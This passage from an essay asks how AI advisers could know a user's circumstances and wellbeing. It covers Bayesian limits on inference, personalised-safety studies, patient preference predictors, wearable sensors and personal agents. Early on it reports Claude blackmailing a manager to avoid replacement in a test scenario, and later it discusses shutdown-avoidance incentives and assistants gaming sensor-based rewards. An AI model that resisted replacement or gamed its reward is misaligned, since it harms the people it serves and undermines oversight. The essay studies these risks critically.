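The patterns reflect the text and also affect the model's behaviour. Anna Kuletskaya's column *Они начинают гадать на нейросетевой гуще, не зная ответа на вопрос*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports the findings that desperation can push the model towards blackmail and that strengthening the pattern for calm makes it less inclined to cheat. The blackmail took place in an invented scenario in which the model, working as a company's email assistant, discovered that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was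 having an affair.

These results qualify Iacoboni's statement, which UCLA Health also reports, that current systems have no persistent internal state that regulates their behaviour. Claude has internal states that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence a person's, but they are mostly not persistent. They tend to represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, which may be a character's or the user's, and do not track how the model itself is doing over time.

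The study does not show that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. The study also does not show that Claude has needs in Damasio's sense, because nothing in the network has to stay within limits for the model to keep existing. The model learned these patterns from the writing of people who did have needs. A pattern for fear that responds to a user's overdose could play part of the role that concern plays in a person, by making the reply more urgent, even if the model does not experience fear.

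### Whose needs would come first

A system with needs of its own might put them before ours. Kadambi and colleagues propose a test of internal stability in which an agent must choose to rest or find food even when this conflicts with its task. Suppose the nurse writes to her assistant at three in the morning, when it is low on whatever serves as its energy. An assistant that did well on that test might leave her waiting.

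Yoshida and Man's formula has the same implication. It gives the Partner's need half the weight of the Possessor's, so when both are Low the Possessor gains 2.94 by eating and only 1.47 by sharing. This does little harm in their simulation, because the food never runs out and the Possessor can feed the Partner at the next step. If only one meal were left, the Possessor would still gain more by eating it than by sharing it. Designers could instead give the other party's need a weight greater than 1, but then the system would help people because of the weight, and its own needs would only make it less likely to help.

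Hunger, fear and exhaustion make most people less patient with others. A nurse at the end of her fourth night shift may snap at a patient she would have comforted on her first.

Kadambi and colleagues could reply that they mean something milder than survival, such as signals that track uncertainty and processing load. A model that slows down when it is uncertain poses no obvious threat to anyone. But such a signal is more like a fuel gauge than hunger, because nothing happens to the model if it ignores the reading. The milder the internal variables are, the less the system has at stake, and giving it something at stake was the reason for adding them. If the system's existence does depend on them, it has a motive to protect itself even when that harms people.

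Leaving needs out does not entirely remove that motive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep itself running. Claude had no hunger and no body to protect in the blackmail scenario, but in some runs it still threatened the manager to avoid being replaced. It may have been pursuing a goal, or continuing the story as a desperate human character would. Either way, a system can act as though its survival mattered without any of the needs that Damasio describes. We cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether its survival, or the nurse's, actually matters to it.

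## What a system cannot see about the person it is helping

Even an adviser that cared about the nurse could not tell from her two words what was wrong. An assistant's reply depends on its input (the message, the conversation so far, and anything it has stored or looked up). If two people's situations produce exactly the same input, both people will get the same reply, or the same chance of each reply if the assistant chooses at random. A more intelligent assistant could not tell the two situations apart either, and could only consider how common each one is.

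Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, makes this exact. For two situations A and B and an input x,

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | B)].

The left-hand side gives the odds of A against B after the input arrives. They equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely A was than B to produce that input. If both were equally likely to produce it, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

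### Two people who want the same diet

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a strict meal plan of 1,200 calories a day to lose six kilos by June. In this example, with invented numbers, 50 of every 1,000 users have an eating disorder, and 8% of them, or 4 people, would send this message. Of the other 950 users, 2%, or 19 people, would send it. The message therefore raises the probability that the sender has an eating disorder from 5% to 4 in 23, or about 17%. That is useful to know, but the assistant still cannot tell from the message which 4 of the 23 senders have one.

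The best reply depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose the plan is worth 10 points to a sender without an eating disorder and does 60 points of harm to a sender with one. A cautious reply, with general advice about losing weight slowly and a suggestion to see a doctor first, is worth 3 points to anybody. The assistant could also ask whether the sender has ever had an eating disorder. Suppose three of the four senders with an eating disorder admit it, the fourth denies it, and the other 19 truthfully say no.

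| What the assistant does | 19 senders without a disorder | 4 senders with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the plan | 190 | −240 | −50 |
| Gives everyone the cautious reply | 57 | 12 | 69 |
| Asks, then gives the plan to those who say no | 190 | −51 | 139 |
| Knows everyone's medical history | 190 | 12 | 202 |

If the assistant doesn't ask the question, it should be cautious with everybody, although 19 of the 23 would be better off with the plan. Asking one question doubles the total and recovers about half of what is lost through ignorance. The woman who denies her disorder sends the same message and answer as 19 other people, so the assistant mistakenly gives her the plan, as a dietitian would over the telephone.

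A question is useful only if some answer would change the reply. If the plan did 200 points of harm instead of 60, giving it to the 20 people who said no would come to 190 − 200 = −10 points. The assistant should then stay cautious even with them, so asking would gain nothing. Questions also take time, and some people will find this one offensive.

Real messages are seldom identical. Someone with an eating disorder might mention a target weight that is too low, or ask how to stop feeling hungry, and a model that has read thousands of such messages could notice these signs. Better models can infer more from the same words. The limit applies to any doubt that remains after a model has used every clue.

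### Advice with and without the circumstances

Two experiments from 2025 measured how much worse models do when they don't know whom they are advising. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 14,000 scenarios for *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, covering seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Half came from Reddit posts, and the researchers generated the other half with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each scenario combined a question with up to ten details about the writer, including age, job, mood, mental health and any history of self-harm. In one, the writer asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love.

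Six models answered each question twice, once with details about the person and once without. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well they fitted the person. It was given the details for every answer, including those written without them. The average score was 2.79 without the details and 4.00 with them.

Some of that rise comes from the scoring. Fit to the person made up a third of the score, and a model that knew nothing about the person could hardly write an answer that fit well. However, GPT-4o's scores on a sample of 350 cases had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human raters. Most of the six models were small, and all are now old.

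Wu and colleagues also tried giving models one detail at a time. Mood and mental health helped far more than most other details. But when a model could have only three details, no fixed set worked well for everybody. Choosing the best three for each scenario did better than always supplying mood, mental health and self-harm history. A good adviser therefore has to choose its questions to suit the case.

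They built a system that works out in advance, for many kinds of question, which details are worth asking for and in what order. When a new user writes, the system finds similar cases and follows their order. After each answer, the model assesses whether it has enough information to reply. Across the six models, the average score was 2.86 with no questions. It rose to 3.56 when the model decided when it had enough information, and to 3.77 when the planned order was added. The full system asked 2.7 questions on average and achieved about three quarters of the improvement that came from the complete set of details.

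The improvement varied a lot between models. QwQ-32B, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, went from 3.13 to 4.55, while a small DeepSeek model went only from 2.64 to 3.07, so a model must also be able to use what it learns. The experiment was easier than real life in that the answers came from the prepared details, so nobody lied, refused to answer or did not know. It included no one like the woman who denies her eating disorder.

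### What people mention unasked

People seldom volunteer many of the important facts, so an assistant has to ask more questions. When Wu and colleagues searched Reddit for usable posts, only 0.4% gave at least seven of the ten details.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined whether the details people do volunteer are enough. They first reversed Wu and colleagues' design, keeping the answers the same and varying the information given to the judge. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. People who work in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients at three levels of vulnerability. Clients at the highest level had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once with no information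 about the user and once for a particular client.

The answers scored about 5, which counts as safe, for an unknown user and 5 or 6 for clients with few problems. For the most vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, in both areas and for all three models. Advice written for an average person can therefore look safe in a test and still be bad for the most vulnerable people. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because nobody checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores. A judge that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses may also mark down almost any advice.

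In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five details about the client to the question, chosen using one of two rankings. For each subject, 10 professionals ranked 14 kinds of detail by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 ordinary users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings were much alike, with the top fives sharing an average of 4.5 details in health and 3.75 in finance. Which ranking the researchers used made no significant difference.

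The five details that people say they would volunteer raised the score for the most vulnerable clients from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for an unknown user. Users would mention nearly the same things that professionals would want to know, but five facts leave out a lot when a person has many problems that make each other worse. No model received all 14 details, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap came from missing facts and how much from the models failing to use the facts they had. It also allowed only one message and one reply, so the model could not ask questions.

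### Choosing a reply for everyone who might be writing

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude with a human professional. Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to, understand the wider situation or remember earlier conversations. It also usually cannot stop to consult a colleague, as a doctor might. Because of these limits, Anthropic concludes that Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high.

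The constitution also recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best across the whole group, much like the diet calculation. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can answer other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers could do little harm.

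When a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their freedom to choose, and generally to favour their freedom. Respect for choice is a good reason to give the diet plan to the 19 people without an eating disorder, but an eating disorder can distort the choice Claude would be respecting, and Claude cannot see who has one.

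When Claude works on its own, such as when it changes files on someone's computer, it should take special care before any destructive step, according to the constitution. Stopping to check with a person is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. The same reasoning applies to the diet, since a question is most valuable just before a mistake that nobody can undo.

A policy for everyone who might be writing can only be as good as the model's understanding of who they are and how they live. Researchers have tested this understanding by asking models to estimate how satisfied people are with their lives.

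### Guessing how satisfied someone is

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to rate how satisfied they are with their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries. They gave four models a description of each person that included age, education, income, health, job, country and sense of freedom, and asked them to predict that person's rating on a scale from 0 to 10. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average.

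For comparison, the researchers used regression, a standard statistical method that adds up the details with a suitable weight for each. It was wrong by 1.37 points, even though it learned its weights from four fifths of the survey's answers, more than 50,000 in all, while the models had only their earlier training. The remaining error is probably mostly due to people who look alike in a survey but do not feel alike. A cleverer method might do somewhat better, but it could not give different predictions for two people with the same description.

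The models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, smallest for those between 6 and 8, and larger again near the top. They also tended to be larger in poorer countries where fewer people use the internet. After adjusting for income, health and other factors, the survey showed national averages from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. They were too low for Mexico and Colombia and too high for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. The models gave too much weight to unemployment and poor health, and three of the four gave too much to education. All four gave too little weight to income and the sense of being free.

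Some of what a system misses about a person comes from ignorance about people in general, which developers can reduce. When researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa are on average less satisfied than people in most other regions, its guesses about people there improved, though a gap remained. Its guesses about Latin America also shifted, although the added sentence had not mentioned that region.

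Newer models have a related problem. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, asked six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries. Among people with similar incomes, the models' predictions varied much less than the real answers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 2.17 for the real answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models, or 24% to 60% lower. The models did correctly predict that poorer people differ more from one another than richer people do. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the real spread, but the companies' default settings differ, so the ranking of the models means little.

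Regression also understated the spread, and it is easy to see why. If Y is a person's answer and X is everything the system knows about that person, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)],

where Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, and E for an average. The total variation is the variation between the averages of different kinds of people, plus the average variation among people of the same kind. A system that gives everyone the average for their kind reproduces the first part and loses the second. It makes the smallest squared error possible with what it knows, and its picture of humanity is still too uniform.

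A nurse of a certain age, income and family situation might therefore get an estimate of 6 when her own answer would be 2. This is probably one reason the errors were largest among the least satisfied people, who are also the ones an adviser most needs to recognise. Many of them must have had troubles that no survey question covered.

Knowledge of the typical person can still be a good start. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Another person's choice reflects preferences that others may not share, whereas a model that has learned from millions of writers may come closer to the common view. For the same reason, the model is likely to be wrong about someone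 whose preferences are unusual.

### What relatives know

When a patient can no longer decide, most American states tell doctors to rely on relatives. The person who decides for the patient is called a *surrogate* and is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. A husband or daughter has a human body and may have shared the patient's life for decades. If those were the things an adviser needed, relatives should be good at saying what the patient would want.

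Researchers use imagined cases to test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In one, the patient imagines having been in a coma for months after a stroke, with little chance of waking, and says whether they would want their heart restarted if it stopped. The surrogate separately guesses the answer. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review, which pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse.

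Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy in that review. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed them were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". If so, some couples become more confident without knowing each other's wishes any better.

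Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because many patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports what 200 patients and their surrogates said about treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right more often.

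Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here 97.5% of the surrogates also answered yes. If their answers had been paired with patients at random, surrogate and patient would have agreed 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. They actually agreed 96.0% of the time, so κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the hardest of the four cases, which concerned joining a medical trial of an unfamiliar design, κ was −0.02. The surrogates knew what people generally want, and knowing the particular patient improved their predictions very little.

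These cases were imagined, and patients may not know what they would want in a coma any better than their relatives do. Relatives also know much that the questions did not cover, such as which music calms the patient. But the results are strong evidence that sharing a human life with someone does not reliably reveal that person's wishes. Like an AI system, the surrogates lacked a fact about one person, and they could have learned it only by asking while the patient could still answer.

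### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the surrogate with a single rule. The rule assumes that every patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not want it. In the published cases for which they had enough information, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These cases were easier than most. The rule used no information about the patient beyond the medical outlook.

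In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to estimate what people who share a patient's characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, tend to want. Critics objected that treating a patient the way similar people want to be treated does not respect that patient. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and interviews.

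In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and their colleagues describe the first predictor to use machine learning, which they built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. That comparison is shaky because, as the stroke study shows, accuracy depends heavily on whether most people want the same thing. A fair test would compare a surrogate, a predictor and a rule that always gives the most common answer, using the same questions about the same patients.

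The personalised version is still untested. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not finished a detailed prototype. Before building their own predictor, Starke and Jox had objected that a language model would not understand a patient's reasons, and they thought respect for the patient requires that understanding. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether Grandpa would want treatment helps even if nobody knows why. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live without being able to speak, and his family could judge how much weight to give it.

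Starke and Jox also worried that a model with little material about a patient would fall back on the view most common in its training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical question for experiments to settle. The worry is still serious, given how much models underestimate the differences between people. A model that did this would be right about most patients but wrong about those with unusual wishes, the people its designers personalized it to help.

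Other critics doubt that the data are reliable, because people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. Hospital records have a different weakness. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of a long-standing mistrust of medicine. A patient who wants every treatment and one who fears that doctors will give up on him too soon may leave the same record, and no analysis of that record can tell them apart, though a conversation might have.

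It is unclear what a predictor of a patient's wishes should predict. A BMJ blog post by people who set out to build one for resuscitation lists several candidates, including the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, and the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussing it. These can differ, and hospitals record only the first. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, and a patient who recovers may have changed in the meantime. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that relatives' guesses are equally hard to check.

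Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound by an accurate prediction when they believe something else would be better for the patient. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. Many thought surrogates should decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five would not have used one. They had based their decisions on what they thought was best for the patient, which even an accurate prediction of the patient's wishes would not have told them.

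## Whether more sensors and personal records close the gap

An assistant can tell two people apart only if something in its input differs, so the obvious remedy is to give it more input. A watch could record that the nurse slept for four hours, a microphone could pick up her flat voice, and her calendar would show an exam on Friday. This data might supply many of the facts that her two words left out, though it would not give the assistant needs of its own.

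No instrument measures wellbeing directly. Engineers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and the inference has two steps:

signal → state → wellbeing.

Suppose a woman's watch records a heart rate of 110, and an AI assistant infers that she is stressed and therefore that her life is going badly. She may not be stressed at all, having just run upstairs. Or she may be stressed because she is about to sit an exam that she has worked towards for two years and wants to take, which doesn't mean her life is going badly. A more accurate heart-rate sensor would prevent neither mistake.

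### Reading emotion from a face

Companies sell software that infers people's emotions from their faces. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with different views on whether this is possible, reviewed more than 1,000 papers. They looked at how often people in a given state make the expected face (reliability), whether people make that face in other states too (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures. On average, adults scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry. That is more often than chance, but software that relied on scowls would still miss most anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

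Suppose the nurse is angry in 50 of every 1,000 moments and scowls in 15 of those; these figures are partly invented. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments, that adds about 47 scowls. Even if a camera detected her scowls perfectly, only about 24% of them would come from anger.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors, who try to make feelings visible, responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise appeared with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the same faces differently when they could read the scenario. How people read faces varies with culture too. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a small community in northern Tanzania read emotions from faces in the way researchers had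 long thought universal.

Faces evidently do carry information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But a link that is clear across 45,000 videos may still be too weak to show what a particular person feels at a particular moment.

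The evidence in Barrett's review is strongest against software that analyzes only faces. A multimodal model could also use the nurse's message and her rota, which is closer to how people interpret one another's expressions. It might then do better than software that only detects scowls, but much of the improvement would come from the message and the rota.

### Asking at random moments

To find out whether a sensor detects sadness, researchers need to compare its readings with another measure of sadness, usually what people report. The most careful way to collect these reports is *experience sampling*, in which people answer prompts at random moments about how they feel right then, as dialysis patients did in a study by Riis and colleagues.

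The prompts come at random because people who chose their own moments might write mainly when something had upset them. With random prompts, the average answer is an estimate of the person's average mood over the whole period. If her mood varies with a standard deviation of s and she answers n prompts, the typical error of that estimate is about

s / √n.

With 49 answers from a nurse whose mood varies by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the error would be about 2/7, or 0.3 points.

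Asking people about the present moment also avoids memory errors. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judge the whole procedure afterwards. The later judgements depended mostly on the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted.

Experience sampling has weaknesses too. A nurse will not answer her phone while she is resuscitating a patient, so her busiest moments are missing from her average. It also measures only feelings, and feelings are all there is to wellbeing only if hedonism is true.

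### Phones, watches and new populations

Many studies have tried to detect depression from people's movements, on the reasonable assumption that depressed people go out less. Müller, Chen and colleagues tested one such procedure on two groups in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (2021). They measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

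The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students, but the same procedure achieved only 0.57, slightly better than guessing, among 5,262 people from across the United States. Retired people, night workers and parents of small children may stay at home for reasons that have little to do with their mood.

A change of year alone can cause problems for algorithms that infer mental health from sensor data. For *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues followed 497 students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021, some of them in more than one year. A phone app recorded their location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, while a wristband recorded steps and sleep. The researchers tested whether 18 algorithms could detect students who had reported at least mild symptoms on questionnaires about depression and anxiety.

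The algorithms could "barely generalize" from one set of students or years to another. The team's own algorithm performed best, but they judged it far from ready for practical use. One reason is that students' behavior changed between years. Their daily steps fell by nearly half after the lockdown of March 2020. An algorithm that had learned in 2018 that depressed students stay in their rooms would have been of little use in spring 2020, when almost all students stayed in theirs.

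The signals were weak. Shorter sleep and more frequent phone unlocking at night had the strongest links with depression, and Xu and colleagues report only that these correlations were above 0.1. About 14.5% of the location features were also missing.

Small studies can make such methods look better than they are. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, rates the evidence in every study as very low quality. In one study, an algorithm detected depression with 88% accuracy from facts such as gender, education and years of study, without any sensor. Those facts seem unlikely to reveal so much about depression in general, so the figure probably reflects something peculiar to the sample.

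*Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review of similar work with psychiatric patients, includes a study of only 16 people. The review also reports that, among people with schizophrenia, the completeness of their phone data and the timing of their survey answers were related to their later symptoms. A gap in someone's records may therefore be informative, although a dead battery could also explain it.

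Adjusting a system to one person or place can help. *PULSE (2026)*, which describes a system for cancer survivors, cites a study in which predictions of mood transferred poorly between countries but could be much stronger when tailored to each country. It also notes that 500 steps may mean different things for people who usually walk different distances. Walking only 500 steps in a day would be alarming for a nurse who covers 15,000 on a shift but might be good progress for someone recovering from surgery.

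This is why *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) treats two questions separately: whether people who stay at home more are more depressed than other people, and whether a person is more depressed than usual in weeks when they stay at home more than usual. An adviser mostly needs the answer to the second. But a system can learn what a quiet week means for the nurse only if she sometimes reports how she feels, so even a personalised system still has to ask.

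### Language models that read wearable data

A language model can add general knowledge to sensor data, such as that people walk less on Christmas Day or sleep badly after an operation. In 2025 Google researchers published PH-LLM, a personal health model made by further training Gemini on sleep and fitness. It correctly answered 79% of multiple-choice questions in sleep medicine and 88% in fitness, while small groups of human experts averaged 76% and 71%. The model also wrote advice based on real people's wearable data. Specialists rated its fitness advice about as highly as experts' advice and its sleep advice somewhat lower.

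The researchers then had the model predict from sensor data how particular people would describe their own sleep. It only matched conventional statistical models built for that purpose. Its knowledge of sleep medicine, though better than the average specialist's, gave it little advantage in predicting how a particular person felt they had slept.

Work from 2026 gives language models a more active role. In PULSE, agents investigate a person's phone data and consider the time of day, location and the person's history to decide when to offer emotional support. *OAK-Mind (2026)* combines several language models with written knowledge about mental health to infer changes in a person's condition without training on sensor data. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data (2026)* describes a system that searches for possible signs of illness. The researchers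 tried it on data from the GLOBEM students to look for patterns that persist from year to year, such as reduced travel and very irregular sleep.

A system that never trained on a particular university's students cannot learn the peculiarities of that university. It may still reproduce common misconceptions about what makes people unhappy. Some models, for example, gave too much weight to unemployment when they estimated how satisfied people were. *Illuminating the Unseen (2024)* also stresses that some groups of users have higher rates of depression than others, so a detector that works well overall could still fail many of the people it is for.

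### Rewarding a system for a better number

Sensor data could be used to train an AI adviser as well as to inform its advice. Developers usually train a model by having people judge whether its advice looks good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that these judges cannot reward a strategy they don't recognize as good. They propose that AI learn from what happens after it acts, using "grounded rewards", which are signals that come from the environment.

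"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of a user who asks a system to "improve my fitness". The system receives a reward calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps. The signals can also come from the user's own reports, such as how tired she is after exercise or how much her head hurts. A health agent connected to a watch could learn from these signals over many months, and might accept worse results in one week if that improved her fitness over the year.

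Suppose that the nurse asks for better health and her assistant's reward is

hours of sleep + steps / 2,000 − (resting heart rate − 60) / 5.

The figures below are invented. The last column is how satisfied she would be with her life, which the formula leaves out.

| What she does | Sleep | Steps | Resting heart rate | Reward | Satisfaction (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 5.5 hours | 9,000 | 70 | 8 | 4 |
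| Moves to day shifts, keeps her course and friends | 7 hours | 8,000 | 65 | 10 | 7 |
| Keeps her night shifts, gives up her course and friends | 8 hours | 10,000 | 65 | 12 | 3 |

An assistant trained on this reward would learn to steer her towards the last option. The sensors would correctly show that she was sleeping more, but her life would be worse. More accurate sensors would not help, because the mistake is in what the assistant is rewarded for. The assistant could also raise its reward without even improving her health, for instance by persuading her to put the watch on a dog.

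Insurers already offer rewards of this type. According to Semafor's *Health CEOs say further gamification is coming to personal health care*, the life insurer John Hancock gives policyholders points toward discounts when data from an Oura ring shows healthy habits such as exercise, meditation and enough sleep. A nurse who works nights would presumably earn fewer points than a day-shift colleague who takes no better care of herself.

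Silver and Sutton answer the problem by making the reward adjustable. A neural network would choose and combine the signals, and the user's feedback would correct the network. If the nurse reported a satisfaction of 3, the network might give less weight to sleep or start counting the evenings she goes out. The system would pursue measured signals from day to day, but her feedback would be the higher goal. They compare this to the way people set targets for one another and change them when someone games the figures. They accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

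The correction works best when she notices the harm quickly and can still undo it. By the time she misses her course, the college may have given her place to somebody else. Her feedback is also a proxy. A system rewarded for her satisfaction could ask for it only when she has slept well, or gradually convince her that she was never suited to studying. And if she came to expect as little as the widows near Calcutta did, she might rate a poor life highly.

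The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Silver and Sutton leave the technical problem of aligning such a system unsolved. A commenter on his post, *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, was tentatively more hopeful, suggesting that developers may have to stop systems from gaming their rewards before those systems can become extremely capable, and that the same work would then improve safety. That is plausible for programming, where a cheat tends to show up as software that doesn't work, but less plausible in a case like that of a nurse who has lost touch with her friends, because anyone who looked only at her sleep figures would count her as a success.

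### Agents that read the mail

Personal agents instead draw on the records people leave in daily life. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and remember details its user mentioned only once. It can connect to services including Google Workspace and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. OpenAI's equivalents, called Dots, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and when they have no task, they look through the connected apps for ways to help, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. While doing so, they can read but not send or change anything.

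OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes another OpenAI example, about a forgotten invoice. In such cases the record is very close to the fact that matters, because a receipt shows what someone paid and almost everybody would like the money back.

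An agent with this access would learn more about the nurse than it could from any camera. It could see four night shifts on her rota, the exam in her calendar, a new loan in her bank account, and messages cancelling three dinners this month. She would not have to explain any of this at the end of a shift, and the agent could tell her apart from many other people who type the same two words.

But the agent would not know why she cancelled the dinners. She may have been too tired, short of money or avoiding somebody, and she may have told her friends she had a cold. The agent would also miss whatever she said aloud on the ward. Other records exist, but an agent may not be able to access them. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer could connect only a personal inbox, while the critical messages were in the work inbox.

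TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on the agent's internal instructions, that Muse updates its files on users every hour and tries to infer goals they "have not said out loud". It might correctly conclude from the nurse's searches that she wants to leave nursing, but she could equally have made those searches for a friend. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* notes a safeguard in the instructions, which tell the agent that an invented detail is worse than a gap.

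### Surveillance and consent

An agent that knows enough about someone to help her also knows enough to influence her. Muse's instructions give the example of a user who "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Knowing when she is easiest to persuade would be as useful for selling her something as for getting her to bed. Meta says that it does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, and that users decide which services to connect and can opt out of having their interactions used in training. According to Engadget, the company also said that purchases through Muse could still affect advertisements "indirectly".

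Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may remain in the chat, and TIME found that Muse is instructed not to point this out. Meta did not dispute the findings. It plans to offer encryption that would prevent even the company from reading the data, but had not done so when the article appeared in October 2026.

The nurse can consent to all this for herself, but not for the people she writes about. Muse can keep a page on each person in a user's life, including what they have in common and any "tensions and alliances". Meta keeps each user's data on a separate virtual computer, so these pages are not combined in one shared file. Still, several users' data may each include a page on a colleague who has never used Muse. The nurse's messages may also mention patients, who told her things because she was their nurse.

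Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of such systems, all of which Barrett and her colleagues had examined.

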